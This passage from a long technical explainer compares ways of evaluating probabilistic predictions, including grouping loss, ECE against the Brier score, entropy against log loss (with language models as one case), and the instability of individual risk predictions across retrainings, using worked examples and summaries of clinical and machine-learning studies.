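The first part is the calibration loss, and the second is the grouping loss, which is the variance of the true probability p among cases that receive the same prediction q. KL divergence, with the true probability as its first argument, also splits into a calibration loss and a grouping loss.

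| Model | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.00073 | 0.00073 |
| Zero | 0.00010 | 0.00073 | 0.00083 |
| Memorising | 0.00835 | 0.00066 | 0.00901 |

Even for the zero model, 88% of the squared error is grouping loss. Recalibration replaces each prediction with the event frequency observed for similar predictions, so it would turn the zero model into the constant one and remove only the other 12% of the error. The grouping loss would remain because recalibration can't separate cases to which the model gave the same prediction.

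### Estimating the grouping loss without known probabilities

Calculating the grouping loss exactly requires knowing p, but event frequencies can reveal part of it if cases with the same prediction differ in some visible way. Suppose a feature splits the constant model's cases into two regions, and the first contains 80% of the high-risk cases and 20% of the low-risk ones. Events happen in 2.9% of cases in the first region and 0.3% in the second. The variance between the two regions' event rates is 0.00012, so the grouping loss is at least that large.

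The true value is 0.00073, so this bound finds only a sixth of it. The rest is variation inside the regions. Finer and better-chosen regions raise the bound, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decision tree to find them. They had to deal with three sources of bias:

- A tree looks for splits that separate the outcomes, so it also finds accidental ones. They fit the tree on one part of the data and measure frequencies on another.
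- Frequencies differ between regions by chance. With 30 cases per region and a true probability of 0.01 everywhere, chance alone would produce an apparent grouping loss of 0.00033. They subtract an estimate of this amount.
- Grouping similar predictions mixes cases that the model did tell apart. With ten equal-width groups, even the accurate model would appear to have a grouping loss of 0.00073. They estimate how event frequency changes with the prediction inside each group, and subtract the variance that this explains.

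In a simulation with known probabilities, the corrected bound came close to the true grouping loss when the regions were small enough, while the uncorrected estimate was far too high. The paper recommends about 15 groups of predictions and roughly a dozen cases per region. For an event with a 1% base rate, most regions of that size would contain no events, so a useful bound would need many regions.

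A simpler way to estimate a lower bound on a model's grouping loss is to recalibrate the model and compare its Brier score with a second model's on the same cases. If the second model's score is lower, the difference is the estimate. Comparing the constant model with the accurate one gives 0.00073, which is the constant model's full grouping loss.

Upper bounds on the grouping loss are much harder to find. The loss can't exceed the average of c(1 − c), but for the constant model that is 0.0099, almost 14 times the true value. Perez-Lebel and colleagues leave a better upper bound to future work. A basic obstacle is that the records can look the same whether everyone has a 1% risk or 1% of people are certain to have the event and no method can find the pattern that identifies them.

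The method for estimating grouping loss was tested on 15 image classifiers, using the probability that each classifier's chosen label was correct. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss on 30,000 unusual images, such as paintings, tattoos and origami. One of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated after recalibration but still overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. The method found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those used in training. A language model that sorted questions by topic also had grouping loss on five topics it had not been trained on, but showed no sign of it on five topics used in its training.

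These results suggest that calibration is least informative when new cases differ from the training data. However, none of the tests involved rare events, and the grouping loss could be large even when its lower bound is near zero.

### Two experiments with opposite advice

Liu and colleagues recommend the Brier score over ECE, and Kumar and colleagues recommend checking ECE first. Both groups rely on simulations in which the probabilities are known or can be estimated by repetition.

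Liu and colleagues trained 11 methods on their face images with invented disease risks, under each of the five risk formulas. They then compared several measures with the squared error between the predicted and true probabilities. In their plots, the Brier score followed this error most consistently, while ECE and AUC did not follow it reliably.

The published results include no correlations for this comparison, but contain enough data to calculate them. A rank correlation of 1 means a measure puts the 11 methods in the same order as the true error does, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

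| Scenario | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Sigmoid | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Centred | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Skewed | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Discrete | 0.77 | 0.65 |

ECE performs better here than its reputation suggests, but worse than the Brier score in every scenario. The gap is largest in the skewed scenario, where probabilities are lowest. There, the deep ensemble, which averages five networks, had the lowest ECE of the 11 methods (0.029) but the third-highest true error. The Brier score also ranked it third worst.

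Noise probably explains part of the gap. With 2,329 test images in 15 groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.02 in the skewed scenario. Most of the methods scored between 0.029 and 0.037, so any real differences are probably small.

Kumar and colleagues simulated forest fires, the spread of a pathogen and a stock market, each on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. They could adjust how random each system was. In the forest fire, for example, a cell that had received enough heat caught fire with a probability between 80% and 100%. For each level of randomness they ran 1,000 simulations, using 700 to train a neural network and 300 to test it. The network took the first 10 frames of a simulation as input and predicted the next 50 for fires, or the next 20 for the other systems.

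Every network was then tested at every level of randomness. In all three systems, ECE was lowest when the training and test levels matched. Squared error showed this pattern only partly, and AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, didn't show it at all. Another test compared fire networks trained at two different levels on new fires from one of those levels. Only the network trained at that level kept a low ECE over the whole forecast.

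For Liu and colleagues, the truth is a separate probability for each face, and a good measure should reflect a prediction's distance from it. Kumar and colleagues instead want to know whether a network has learned the right random process. They define the truth as the share of simulations from the same starting point in which a cell ends up burning, but their main test checks whether a score reveals a mismatch in the level of randomness, rather than measuring each prediction's distance from that share.

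ECE can detect when a network was trained on fires that spread too easily, because that network will predict too much fire overall, which is a calibration error. Given enough data, a perfect network's expected ECE also stays near zero however random the system is, while its squared error rises with the randomness of the outcomes. Squared error is therefore hard to compare between test sets, though it can still be used to compare models on the same test set. When Kumar and colleagues compared their two fire networks on the same fires, squared error grew faster for the mismatched one.

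ECE was also poor at detecting weaker networks. When Kumar and colleagues tested four designs of decreasing quality, squared error became clearly worse but ECE hardly changed. They describe a low ECE as necessary but not sufficient.

Their definition of the truth also differs from the true probability used here, because it ignores the 10 frames that the network has seen. If those frames show a fire moving north, the correct probabilities for the northern cells are higher than the averages for those cells over all simulations from the same start. A network that used the frames well would therefore make predictions that differ from the truth as they define it.

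Kumar and colleagues used records of real wildfires in the United States to compare five networks that predict which square kilometres will burn the next day.

| Network | AUC-PR | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.330 | 0.0096 | 0.0023 |
| AR-NCA | 0.279 | 0.0099 | 0.0012 |
| SegFormer | 0.273 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 |
| Conv-CA | 0.263 | 0.0146 | 0.0207 |
| Conv-AE | 0.247 | 0.0124 | 0.0119 |

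Conv-AE and Conv-CA score worst on all three measures, so a first check with ECE would not be misleading for those two. Among the other three models, AR-NCA has the best ECE, but the Brier score suggests that U-Net's probabilities are more accurate.

Kumar and colleagues also note that Conv-AE's ECE was low for fires that changed position abruptly, where its classification measures were worst. For the 836 fires with the least overlap between one day and the next, ECE was 0.005 and recall was 2.8%. They think this suggests that ECE captures a different aspect of performance. A simpler explanation is that these fires were often small. A network that predicts almost no fire has an ECE close to the share of cells that burn, so its ECE is low whenever few cells burn.

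A model that gave every cell the same probability, equal to the share of cells that burned in the test data, would have an ECE of 0, lower than that of any of the five networks, but it would not help anyone decide where to send a fire crew.

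## What the entropy of predictions shows

The constant and accurate models are both calibrated, but the constant model's predictions express more uncertainty. Prediction entropy measures that uncertainty. For a single prediction it is

h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

and for a model it is the average of h(q) over all cases, in nats. It is 0 when q is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, 0.693, when q is 0.5. It is also the log loss we would expect if the prediction were the true probability.

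| Model | Prediction entropy |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.0376 |
| Constant | 0.0560 |
| Zero | 0 |
| Memorising | 0 |

The formula contains neither p nor y, so anyone can calculate the entropy for new cases before the outcomes are known. For the same reason, entropy measures how confident a model is, not whether its predictions are right. The two models with the worst probabilities have the lowest entropy. A prediction of 0.999 for a case with a true probability of 0.001 has the same entropy as the correct prediction of 0.001.

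### Reading entropy against the base rate

When events are rare, the predictions of both good and bad models have an entropy close to zero. The entropy of a single prediction is 0.305 at q = 0.091, 0.056 at 0.01 and 0.008 at 0.001. The accurate model's average of 0.0376 is the correct amount of uncertainty for these cases, although it looks like near-certainty on a scale that runs to 0.693.

It is better to compare a model's entropy with the entropy of the base rate, which is 0.0560 here. The accurate model's entropy is 0.0376, or 67% of that. If the base rate were 0.1%, its entropy would be 0.0079, and 0.0376 would be nearly five times what a model that ignored its input should have.

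When an event's base rate is below 50% and a model's average entropy is above the entropy of the base rate, the model's predictions are too high on average. This is because the curve h(q) bends downwards, so the average entropy can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction. For example, the model whose predictions are all five times too high has an entropy of 0.0972. An average entropy below that of the base rate is harder to interpret, since it could come from real knowledge about the cases or from overconfidence.

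### Comparing entropy with log loss

Recorded outcomes can help to tell these two apart. If entropy is the log loss that a model's predictions imply, it should match the log loss the model actually gets. For one case, the difference is

[−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)] − [−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)] = (p − q) ln((1 − q)/q)

so over all cases

expected log loss − prediction entropy = mean of (p − q) ln((1 − q)/q)

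*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version that holds for any proper scoring rule. With real data, the average log loss on recorded outcomes replaces the expected log loss, so we don't need to know p.

For a calibrated model, the difference between the log loss and the average entropy of the predictions is zero, because among cases with the same q the logarithm is constant and p − q averages zero. The difference is zero for both the accurate and constant models, which have log losses of 0.0376 and 0.0560. It is infinite for the zero and memorising models, which have infinite log loss and zero entropy.

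When q is below 0.5, the logarithm is positive, so log loss is higher than entropy if the model underestimates small probabilities and lower if it overestimates them. A log loss higher than entropy means the model is overconfident. The table shows three flawed models, one of which halves every true probability.

| Model | q, low risk | q, high risk | Log loss | Entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
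| Halved | 0.0005 | 0.0455 | 0.0396 | 0.0224 | +0.017 |
| Inflated fivefold | 0.005 | 0.455 | 0.0716 | 0.0972 | −0.026 |
| Timid | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.0408 | 0.0496 | −0.009 |

The halved model's log loss is only 5% higher than the accurate model's, which would be easy to overlook, but its entropy is 40% lower. With 10,000 recorded outcomes, the difference between the accurate model's log loss and entropy varies by chance by about 0.003 in either direction, so the halved model's difference of 0.017 is clear evidence of a problem.

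The logarithm also determines how much each error counts, and it is 4.6 at q = 0.01, 13.8 at one in a million, and close to zero near q = 0.5. In the inflated model, the high-risk predictions are off by 0.364 and the low-risk ones by only 0.004, yet the low-risk cases contribute about three quarters of the difference. At exactly 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so the check can't detect errors there, as Gollakota and colleagues point out. A model that gave every case a probability of 0.5 would have a log loss and an entropy of 0.693, so it would pass the check while predicting 5,000 events instead of 100.

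### Errors that cancel

The difference between log loss and entropy is an average, so positive and negative errors can cancel. Suppose a model predicts 0.005 for the low-risk cases, which is five times the true value, and 0.034 for the high-risk cases, which is less than half the true value. Its log loss and entropy are both 0.0432.

Adding up the predictions would reveal the problem here, because they sum to 79 events instead of 100. If a model predicts the right number of events and its log loss on the same data equals its entropy, the calibration regression described earlier has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Both checks are needed, since the timid model predicts the right total but fails the entropy check, and the model that always outputs 0.5 passes the entropy check despite predicting the wrong total. With three or more different predictions, though, errors can still cancel in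 both checks.

The constant model passes both, but splitting the cases by risk shows what the average hides:

| Cases | Constant model's log loss | Constant model's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.015 | 0.056 |
| High risk | 0.428 | 0.056 |
| All | 0.056 | 0.056 |

In practice nobody knows which cases are high-risk, but a second model may be able to find them. Gollakota and colleagues train one to predict the first model's loss on each case from the case's features and the first model's prediction. If the second model predicts the losses better than the entropy of the first model's predictions does, the first model's probabilities are wrong for some identifiable group of cases. They prove that finding such a loss predictor is roughly as hard as finding a group in which the first model is miscalibrated.

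The experiments used six kinds of model on credit default and bank marketing data, with squared error as the loss. The loss predictors had the largest advantage for the models with the largest calibration errors within groups. For rare events, individual losses are very noisy because nearly all are tiny and a few are huge, so the method would probably need many events.

### Comparing entropy with the entropy of the truth

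When the true probabilities are known, their entropy can be computed too. In the worked example, it is 0.0376. A calibrated model's expected log loss equals its entropy, so its entropy minus that of the true probabilities is its KL divergence, with the true probability as the first argument. For the constant model, this is 0.0560 − 0.0376 = 0.0184, the value found earlier. Lower entropy is therefore better among calibrated models, and none can have lower entropy than the true probabilities.

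Without calibration, a match proves very little. A model could predict 0.091 for 1,000 of the low-risk cases and 0.001 for all other cases, including every high-risk one. It would predict each probability as often as the accurate model does, but assign many of them to the wrong cases. Its entropy would still be exactly 0.0376 and its predictions would still add up to 100 events, but its log loss would be 0.0790, much worse than the constant model's.

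Comparing entropies case by case is stricter, but it has a similar weakness, because it ignores which answer is more likely. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using ChaosNLI, in which 100 people had chosen among three answers for each pair of sentences. For each pair, they subtracted the entropy of the people's votes from the entropy of the model's prediction. To account for which answers were more likely, they also measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates the entropy comparison's weakness with two different predictions that both have the same entropy as the human votes.

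Baan and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's predictions more or less confident by dividing its raw scores by one constant. The average gap in entropy fell by 30%, from 0.30 to 0.21, but the average distance fell by only 15%, from 0.26 to 0.22. The model's ranking of the three answers matched the human ranking for 62% of the sentence pairs both before and after, because temperature scaling can't change a ranking. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) also reports both kinds of measure, using a distance to show whether model and human choices differ and an entropy gap to show whether excess confidence contributes to the difference.

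Entropy may still help pick out the uncertain cases even if its level is wrong, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested eight image classifiers on everyday objects and facial expressions. The rank correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55.

They also report a more dramatic figure, that on 50.4% of all the object pictures, people disagreed at least once but all eight models chose the same label. We can learn little about the models' probabilities from this, because eight perfect models would always agree on the most likely label, however divided people were. It is also much easier for eight models to be unanimous than for about 50 people, one of whom may have clicked the wrong button.

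### Raising entropy during training

Neural networks are often overconfident, and one remedy is to reward entropy in training. The network then minimises

log loss − λ × prediction entropy

where λ sets the strength of the reward. Liu and colleagues included this method in their tests on face images with invented disease risks. The table gives the squared error against the true probabilities, in hundredths. Platt scaling, shown for comparison, leaves the training alone and corrects the finished network's outputs with a logistic regression on held-out data.

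| Scenario | Ordinary training | With entropy penalty | With Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.21 | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| Sigmoid | 6.16 | 7.02 | 5.78 |
| Centred | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Skewed | 0.40 | 1.18 | 0.39 |
| Discrete | 2.24 | 2.84 | 2.06 |

The penalty helped considerably in the linear scenario but almost tripled the error in the skewed one, where most risks are low. A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that predicting the base rate for every face in the skewed scenario would have given an error of about 0.7, lower than the penalised network's.

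KL divergence in the skewed scenario rose even more, from 0.0179 to 0.1074. Liu and colleagues calculate KL divergence with the predicted probability first, which penalises overestimates of small risks more heavily than putting the true probability first. For example, a prediction of 0.1 for a true risk of 0.01 scores 0.144 in their version and 0.071 in the other.

The harm comes from discouraging confident predictions, and its size follows from the formula. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the best prediction for a case with true probability p:

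q − p = λ q(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q)

With λ = 0.1, the network predicts 0.409 for an event whose true probability is 0.4, which is a small error. But it predicts 0.017 when the true probability is 0.01, and 0.0025 when it is 0.001. The relative error grows as events get rarer, and more training data would not remove it. Even an impossible event gets a prediction of about 0.000045, so the network could never correctly predict a one-in-a-million risk.

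The results on real data fit this explanation. The penalty slightly improved the Brier score for cancer survival and rain forecasts, where probabilities near the middle are common, but for car collisions in dashcam videos it worsened the Brier score from 0.086 to 0.111 and the ECE from 0.044 to 0.145. Platt scaling seems safer for rare events because it uses observed outcomes to determine which way to adjust the predictions.

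### Entropy and log loss in language models

The same comparison applies to language models, which give a probability to every possible next token. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared each model's log loss on human text with its entropy on text it generated. They expressed both as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss or entropy per word, and is roughly the number of plausible next words. For GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own text, so its entropy was about 0.95 nats per word higher than its log loss.

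GPT-2's entropy was too high, which is the opposite of the overconfidence common in classifiers. The formula for yes-or-no events has a direct counterpart for text. The difference between log loss and entropy is the sum, over all possible texts, of (p − q) × (−ln q), where p is a text's true probability and q is the model's. Because −ln q is large for strange texts, giving them slightly too much probability in total can add a lot of entropy. Braverman and colleagues prove that a model with a very small KL divergence per word can still have a large gap between log loss and entropy over a long text.

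In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) call a model entropy calibrated if its entropy equals its log loss. They tested four families of models, from 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and computer code. Before training to follow instructions, the models had entropy well above their log loss, and the gap grew as the generated text got longer.

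Larger models were hardly better on ordinary text, where the gap scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.05, compared with −0.3 for code. Cao and colleagues calculate that even with an exponent of −0.10, cutting the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

Cao and colleagues suggest that rare events are the cause. Eventually a model generates a token that it saw only once in training, can't predict well what should follow, and produces worse text from then on. In a simple version of this theory, the chance of generating such a token scales as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data and α describes how quickly word frequencies drop from common to rare words. Ordinary text has an α of about 1, so the exponent is near 0. Code has an α of about 1.5, so the exponent is about −0.33. The match with the measured values is encouraging, but it is based on three data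 sets, and Cao and colleagues say that more are needed.

A model can become entropy calibrated by getting worse at predicting human text. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model favour likely tokens more strongly, reduced entropy but raised log loss. Training models to follow instructions had the same effects and left the largest ones with too little entropy. The definition of entropy calibration also compares only averages, so a model that was repetitive on half its prompts and incoherent on the other half could pass. Cao and colleagues note that grouping prompts by entropy would give a stricter test.

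They also prove that, in theory, a model can close the gap without raising its log loss, by adjusting each token's probability according to how much entropy is likely to follow it. Their procedure is too slow to use. In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, Ahmed and Singh (2026) developed a faster method based on a similar idea, which looks only a limited number of tokens ahead. Language models acting as judges preferred its stories and summaries to those from standard methods, and it did better on mathematics problems. These results concern the quality of the text, which can improve without the model giving more accurate probabilities to rare events.

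## What the variance of predictions shows

"Prediction variance" can mean how much one model's predictions differ across cases, or how much the prediction for a single case varies across retrainings, when someone retrains the model on new data or with a new random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). A report that doesn't say which variance it gives is easy to misread. A model needs some variance across cases to tell high risks from low ones, whereas variance across retrainings only adds error.

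### Variance across cases

For a calibrated model, more variance across cases means a better Brier score. Among the cases that get a prediction of q, a fraction q end in an event, so their average squared difference from the outcome is q(1 − q), or q − q². Over all cases, the average of q is the base rate b, and the average of q² is b² plus the variance of q. Therefore

Brier score of a calibrated model = b(1 − b) − variance of q

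For any model, calibrated or not,

Brier score = variance of q + variance of y − 2 × covariance of q and y + (mean of q − b)²

The covariance is the average of (q − mean of q)(y − b), and it is positive when events tend to follow higher predictions. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Vieira, 2026) traces this identity to work by Yates in 1982. The variance of y is 0.0099 in the worked example.

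| Model | Variance of q | Covariance of q and y | (Mean of q − b)² | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.00073 | 0.00073 | 0 | 0.00917 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00990 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.00010 | 0.01000 |
| Memorising | 0.00990 | 0.00081 | 0 | 0.01818 |

Variance in the predictions improves the Brier score only if their covariance with the outcomes is more than half that variance. The memorising model has the worst Brier score of the four models because its variance is almost 14 times the accurate model's, while its covariance is only slightly higher. Its variance is so high because every prediction is 0 or 1.

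Vieira rearranges the identity to show that a score of 0 requires the right mean, a correlation of 1 with the outcomes, and predictions that vary as much as the outcomes do. The memorising model meets two of these conditions exactly, since its mean is 0.01 and its variance is 0.0099. If the correlation is r, the Brier score is lowest when the standard deviation of the predictions is r times that of the outcomes. The accurate model has an r of 0.27, so its variance should be about a fourteenth of the outcomes' variance, and it is. Vieira advises forecasters to match the variability of the outcomes while keeping the correlation as high as possible, but matching it is best only when r is 1, which requires foreseeing every outcome.

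The covariance of q and the outcome, divided by the variance of q, equals 1 for any calibrated model whose predictions vary, so it gives a simple check. It is 0.08 for the memorising model, 0.2 for the model whose predictions are all five times too high, and 1.8 for the model whose predictions are too close to the average. Unlike the calibration slope, it works with predictions of exactly 0 or 1.

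### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 Murphy split the Brier score in another way, by grouping cases that have the same prediction. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives it as

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

With c for the event rate among cases that share a prediction, the parts are:

- Reliability is the average of (q − c)², the calibration loss described earlier. Despite its name, lower is better.
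- Resolution is the average of (c − b)², or how much event rates differ between groups with different predictions.
- Uncertainty is b(1 − b), the score of a model that always predicts the base rate.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 0.00073 | 0.0099 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Zero | 0.00010 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Memorising | 0.00835 | 0.00007 | 0.0099 |

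A calibrated model's resolution equals the variance of its predictions across cases. The memorising model's predictions have a variance of 0.0099 but almost no resolution, because events occur after 9.1% of its predictions of 1 and 0.9% of its predictions of 0. Resolution and grouping loss add up to the variance of the true probabilities, which is 0.00073 here. The accurate model therefore captures all of the variation in the true probabilities, while the memorising model captures about 9%.

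Siegert gives an example of how overconfidence can cancel out good resolution. The true probability is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55. A forecaster reports it exactly, except that they say 1 whenever it is 0.55. Their reliability term is 0.034 and their resolution is 0.029, so they would have scored better by saying 0.30 every time.

Resolution also doesn't measure whether predictions are higher for the cases with higher risk. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a classifier that gets every label backwards has the maximum resolution. In the worked example, the backwards model, which gives 0.011 to the low-risk cases and 0.001 to the high-risk ones, has the same resolution as the accurate model.

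With real data, chance differences between groups inflate the estimated resolution. If a model's predictions were random and researchers sorted 1,000 cases into ten groups, the estimated resolution would be about 0.00009, an eighth of the accurate model's. Siegert describes a correction that removes most of this bias but can produce negative estimates.

### Sharpness

In 2007 Gneiting and colleagues proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, and it depends only on the predictions. For yes-or-no events, one way to measure it is the average of q(1 − q), which is 0 when every prediction is 0 or 1. The zero and memorising models are perfectly sharp, which is why calibration has to come first. For a calibrated model, the average of q(1 − q) equals the Brier score, so the sharpest calibrated model has the lowest Brier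 score.

Vieira uses "sharpness" in an older sense, from Sanders (1963), to mean the average of c(1 − c). This measure depends on event rates, and the memorising model does badly on it, scoring 0.0098 against the constant model's 0.0099. The two definitions agree only for calibrated models.

### Bias and variance across retrainings

Suppose a team trains a model many times, each time on a fresh data set of the same size. For a case with true probability p, the predictions average m and have variance v. We can write q − p as (q − m) + (m − p) and square it. The cross term averages zero because q − m does, which leaves

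expected value of (q − p)² = (m − p)² + v

Averaging the predictions of infinitely many retrainings would remove the variance, v, from the error and leave only the squared bias, (m − p)².

The constant and memorising models are opposite extremes. The table shows a high-risk case from the worked example, assuming 10,000 training cases and a memorising model that picks a different 100 high-risk cases each time.

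| Model | Average prediction | Squared bias | Variance across retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.01 | 0.0066 | 0.000001 |
| Memorising | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.09 |

The memorising model is almost unbiased, and 99.9% of its squared error over all 10,000 cases comes from variance. Averaging many independent retrainings would cut that error from 0.009 to about 0.00001. The average would need to include at least 13 retrainings to beat the constant model.

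Separating bias from variance requires known true probabilities and repeated training. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues had both but reported only the total error. When the true probabilities came from a logistic regression, increasing the sample from 1,182 to 15,105 patients reduced the typical mean absolute error of logistic regression's predictions, measured against those probabilities, from 0.016 to 0.004. The random forest's error fell only from 0.036 to 0.033. More data usually reduces variance, so much of the forest's remaining error is probably bias.

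### Why a biased model can still classify well

In 1997 Jerome Friedman showed that bias and variance affect classification error and squared error very differently. An error in the predicted probability q changes a yes-or-no decision only if the threshold lies between q and the true probability p. If the predictions for a case roughly follow a normal distribution across retrainings, the chance of a wrong decision depends on which side of the threshold their average falls and how many standard deviations away it is.

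Take a case with p = 0.091 and a threshold of 0.05, so that acting is the right decision.

| Predictions across retrainings | Average | Standard deviation | Expected squared error | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.091 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 15% |
| Far too high | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.046 | almost none |
| Too low, variable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.0035 | 63% |
| Too low, stable | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0027 | 84% |

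The model that predicts 0.30 on average has 29 times the squared error of the unbiased one, yet it almost always leads to the right decision. When the average is on the wrong side of the threshold, reducing the variance lowers the squared error but makes the decisions worse.

Friedman used this argument to explain why simple methods often classify well even though their probability estimates are poor. One such method is naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent once the outcome is fixed.

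### How unstable individual predictions are

Nobody can usually collect hundreds of fresh data sets, so researchers imitate them by resampling the one they have. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend this bootstrap procedure:

1. Draw a sample of the same size from the training data with replacement. Some cases will appear more than once, and about 37% will not appear at all.
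2. Repeat the whole model-building process on that sample, including any selection of inputs and settings.
3. Use the new model to predict the original cases.
4. Do this at least 200 times, and look at the spread of predictions for each case.

They summarise the results as the average absolute difference between the original model's predictions and the bootstrap models' predictions. Confusingly, they call this the mean absolute prediction error too. It measures only instability, so the constant model would do very well on it.

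Riley and Collins applied the procedure to GUSTO-I, a trial of heart-attack patients in which 7% died within 30 days.

| Model | Patients | Deaths | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40,830 | 2,851 | 0.0027 |
| Logistic regression | 300 | 21 | 0.03 |
| Random forest, default settings | 752 | 53 | 0.047 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 752 | 53 | 0.019 |

With a random forest on default settings, the bootstrap models could give estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.5 for a patient whose original estimate was 0.1. The sample had 752 patients, the recommended minimum for a logistic regression with these predictors.

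Summary measures can hide this instability. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, trained a logistic regression on 500 of the same patients. For a patient with an estimated risk of 0.2, the bootstrap models' estimates ranged from about 0 to 0.8, but 95% of those models had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.82.

Riley and Collins note that estimates close to zero tend to be more stable, which is true of absolute differences. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, found that these estimates are not more stable relative to the risk. They drew 1,000 samples of each size from the records of about 1.9 million women and trained a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk on each sample. The table shows the typical distance, in percentage points, between the 5th and 95th percentiles of one woman's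 predictions.

| Women in each sample | Risk of 4–5% | Risk of 19–20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.77 | 3.22 |
| 10,000 | 2.49 | 10.59 |
| 1,434 (recommended minimum) | 6.79 | 29.21 |

With a sample of 10,000 women, the range of different models' predictions for the same woman was about half her risk, whether that risk was low or high. At the recommended minimum sample size, the range was about one and a half times the risk, so a woman with a 4.5% risk might get 2% from one model and 9% from another. Keeping only the third of models with the highest AUC narrowed the range by less than a fifth at a sample size of 10,000.

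The range shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as the 1/√(np) rule for sampled probabilities suggests, but it is much wider than the rule would give. A sample of 10,000 women has about 440 events, enough to estimate the overall event rate to a range of about 16% of its value. That is a third of the range for an individual woman, whose prediction is less certain because it depends on 13 coefficients, all estimated from the same 440 events.

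Some variation in predictions does not come from the data. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained models 100 times on simulated data with known risks. The table shows the width of the range containing the central 95% of predictions for cases with a true risk below 0.1.

| Training cases | Logistic regression, new data | Neural network, new data | Neural network, new seed only |
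|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.104 | 0.205 | 0.036 |
| 5,000 | 0.033 | 0.076 | 0.049 |

With 5,000 training cases, the two kinds of model had almost the same log loss, but the network's predictions for low-risk cases varied more than twice as much as the other model's. Miller and Blume describe the effect of the seed as comparable to that of new data. For low-risk cases, this overstates the seed's effect at 500 training cases, where it was about a sixth as large as the effect of new data, but is more accurate at 5,000. More data did not reduce the seed's effect.

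The threshold was about 0.53, so decisions about these low-risk cases almost never changed between retrainings, as Friedman's argument implies. However, half of the simulated cases ended in an event, so the exact widths may not apply to rare events.

### Variation that retraining does not reveal

Retraining one method on similar data shows only part of the uncertainty, because researchers could also have chosen another method or defined the inputs differently. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, compared five methods on 6,087 patients who might have had a blood clot in a leg vein. The AUCs were all between 0.81 and 0.84, but one low-risk patient got these estimates:

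| Method | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | 0.011 |
| Neural network | 0.012 |
| Ridge regression | 0.028 |
| Support vector machine | 0.10 |

Doctors commonly use a threshold of 0.02 for this condition, so the choice of method would determine what happens to this patient. Some of the disagreement comes from the poor calibration of the random forest and the support vector machine. Logistic regression and the neural network were well calibrated and gave nearly the same prediction.

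In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of method, input definitions and hospital affects the predicted probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They trained 59,400 models for each sample size. With 10,000 training patients, the central 95% of predictions for one patient spanned 0.04 on average when only the sample changed, and 0.39 when those choices changed too. About 37% of the tumours were malignant, and Barreñada and colleagues expect narrower ranges for rare events. But the choices should still matter for rare events, because a larger sample doesn't determine which method or hospital to use.

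Instability also makes test results less certain, by an amount that depends on the measure. The usual confidence interval for a model's score treats the model as fixed and includes only the uncertainty from the limited test sample. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) adds the variance that comes from training. In its case study, training accounted for 12% of the total variance of the Brier score but 78% for the calibration slope, so a larger test set would do little to make the slope more certain.

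### Why agreement between models proves little

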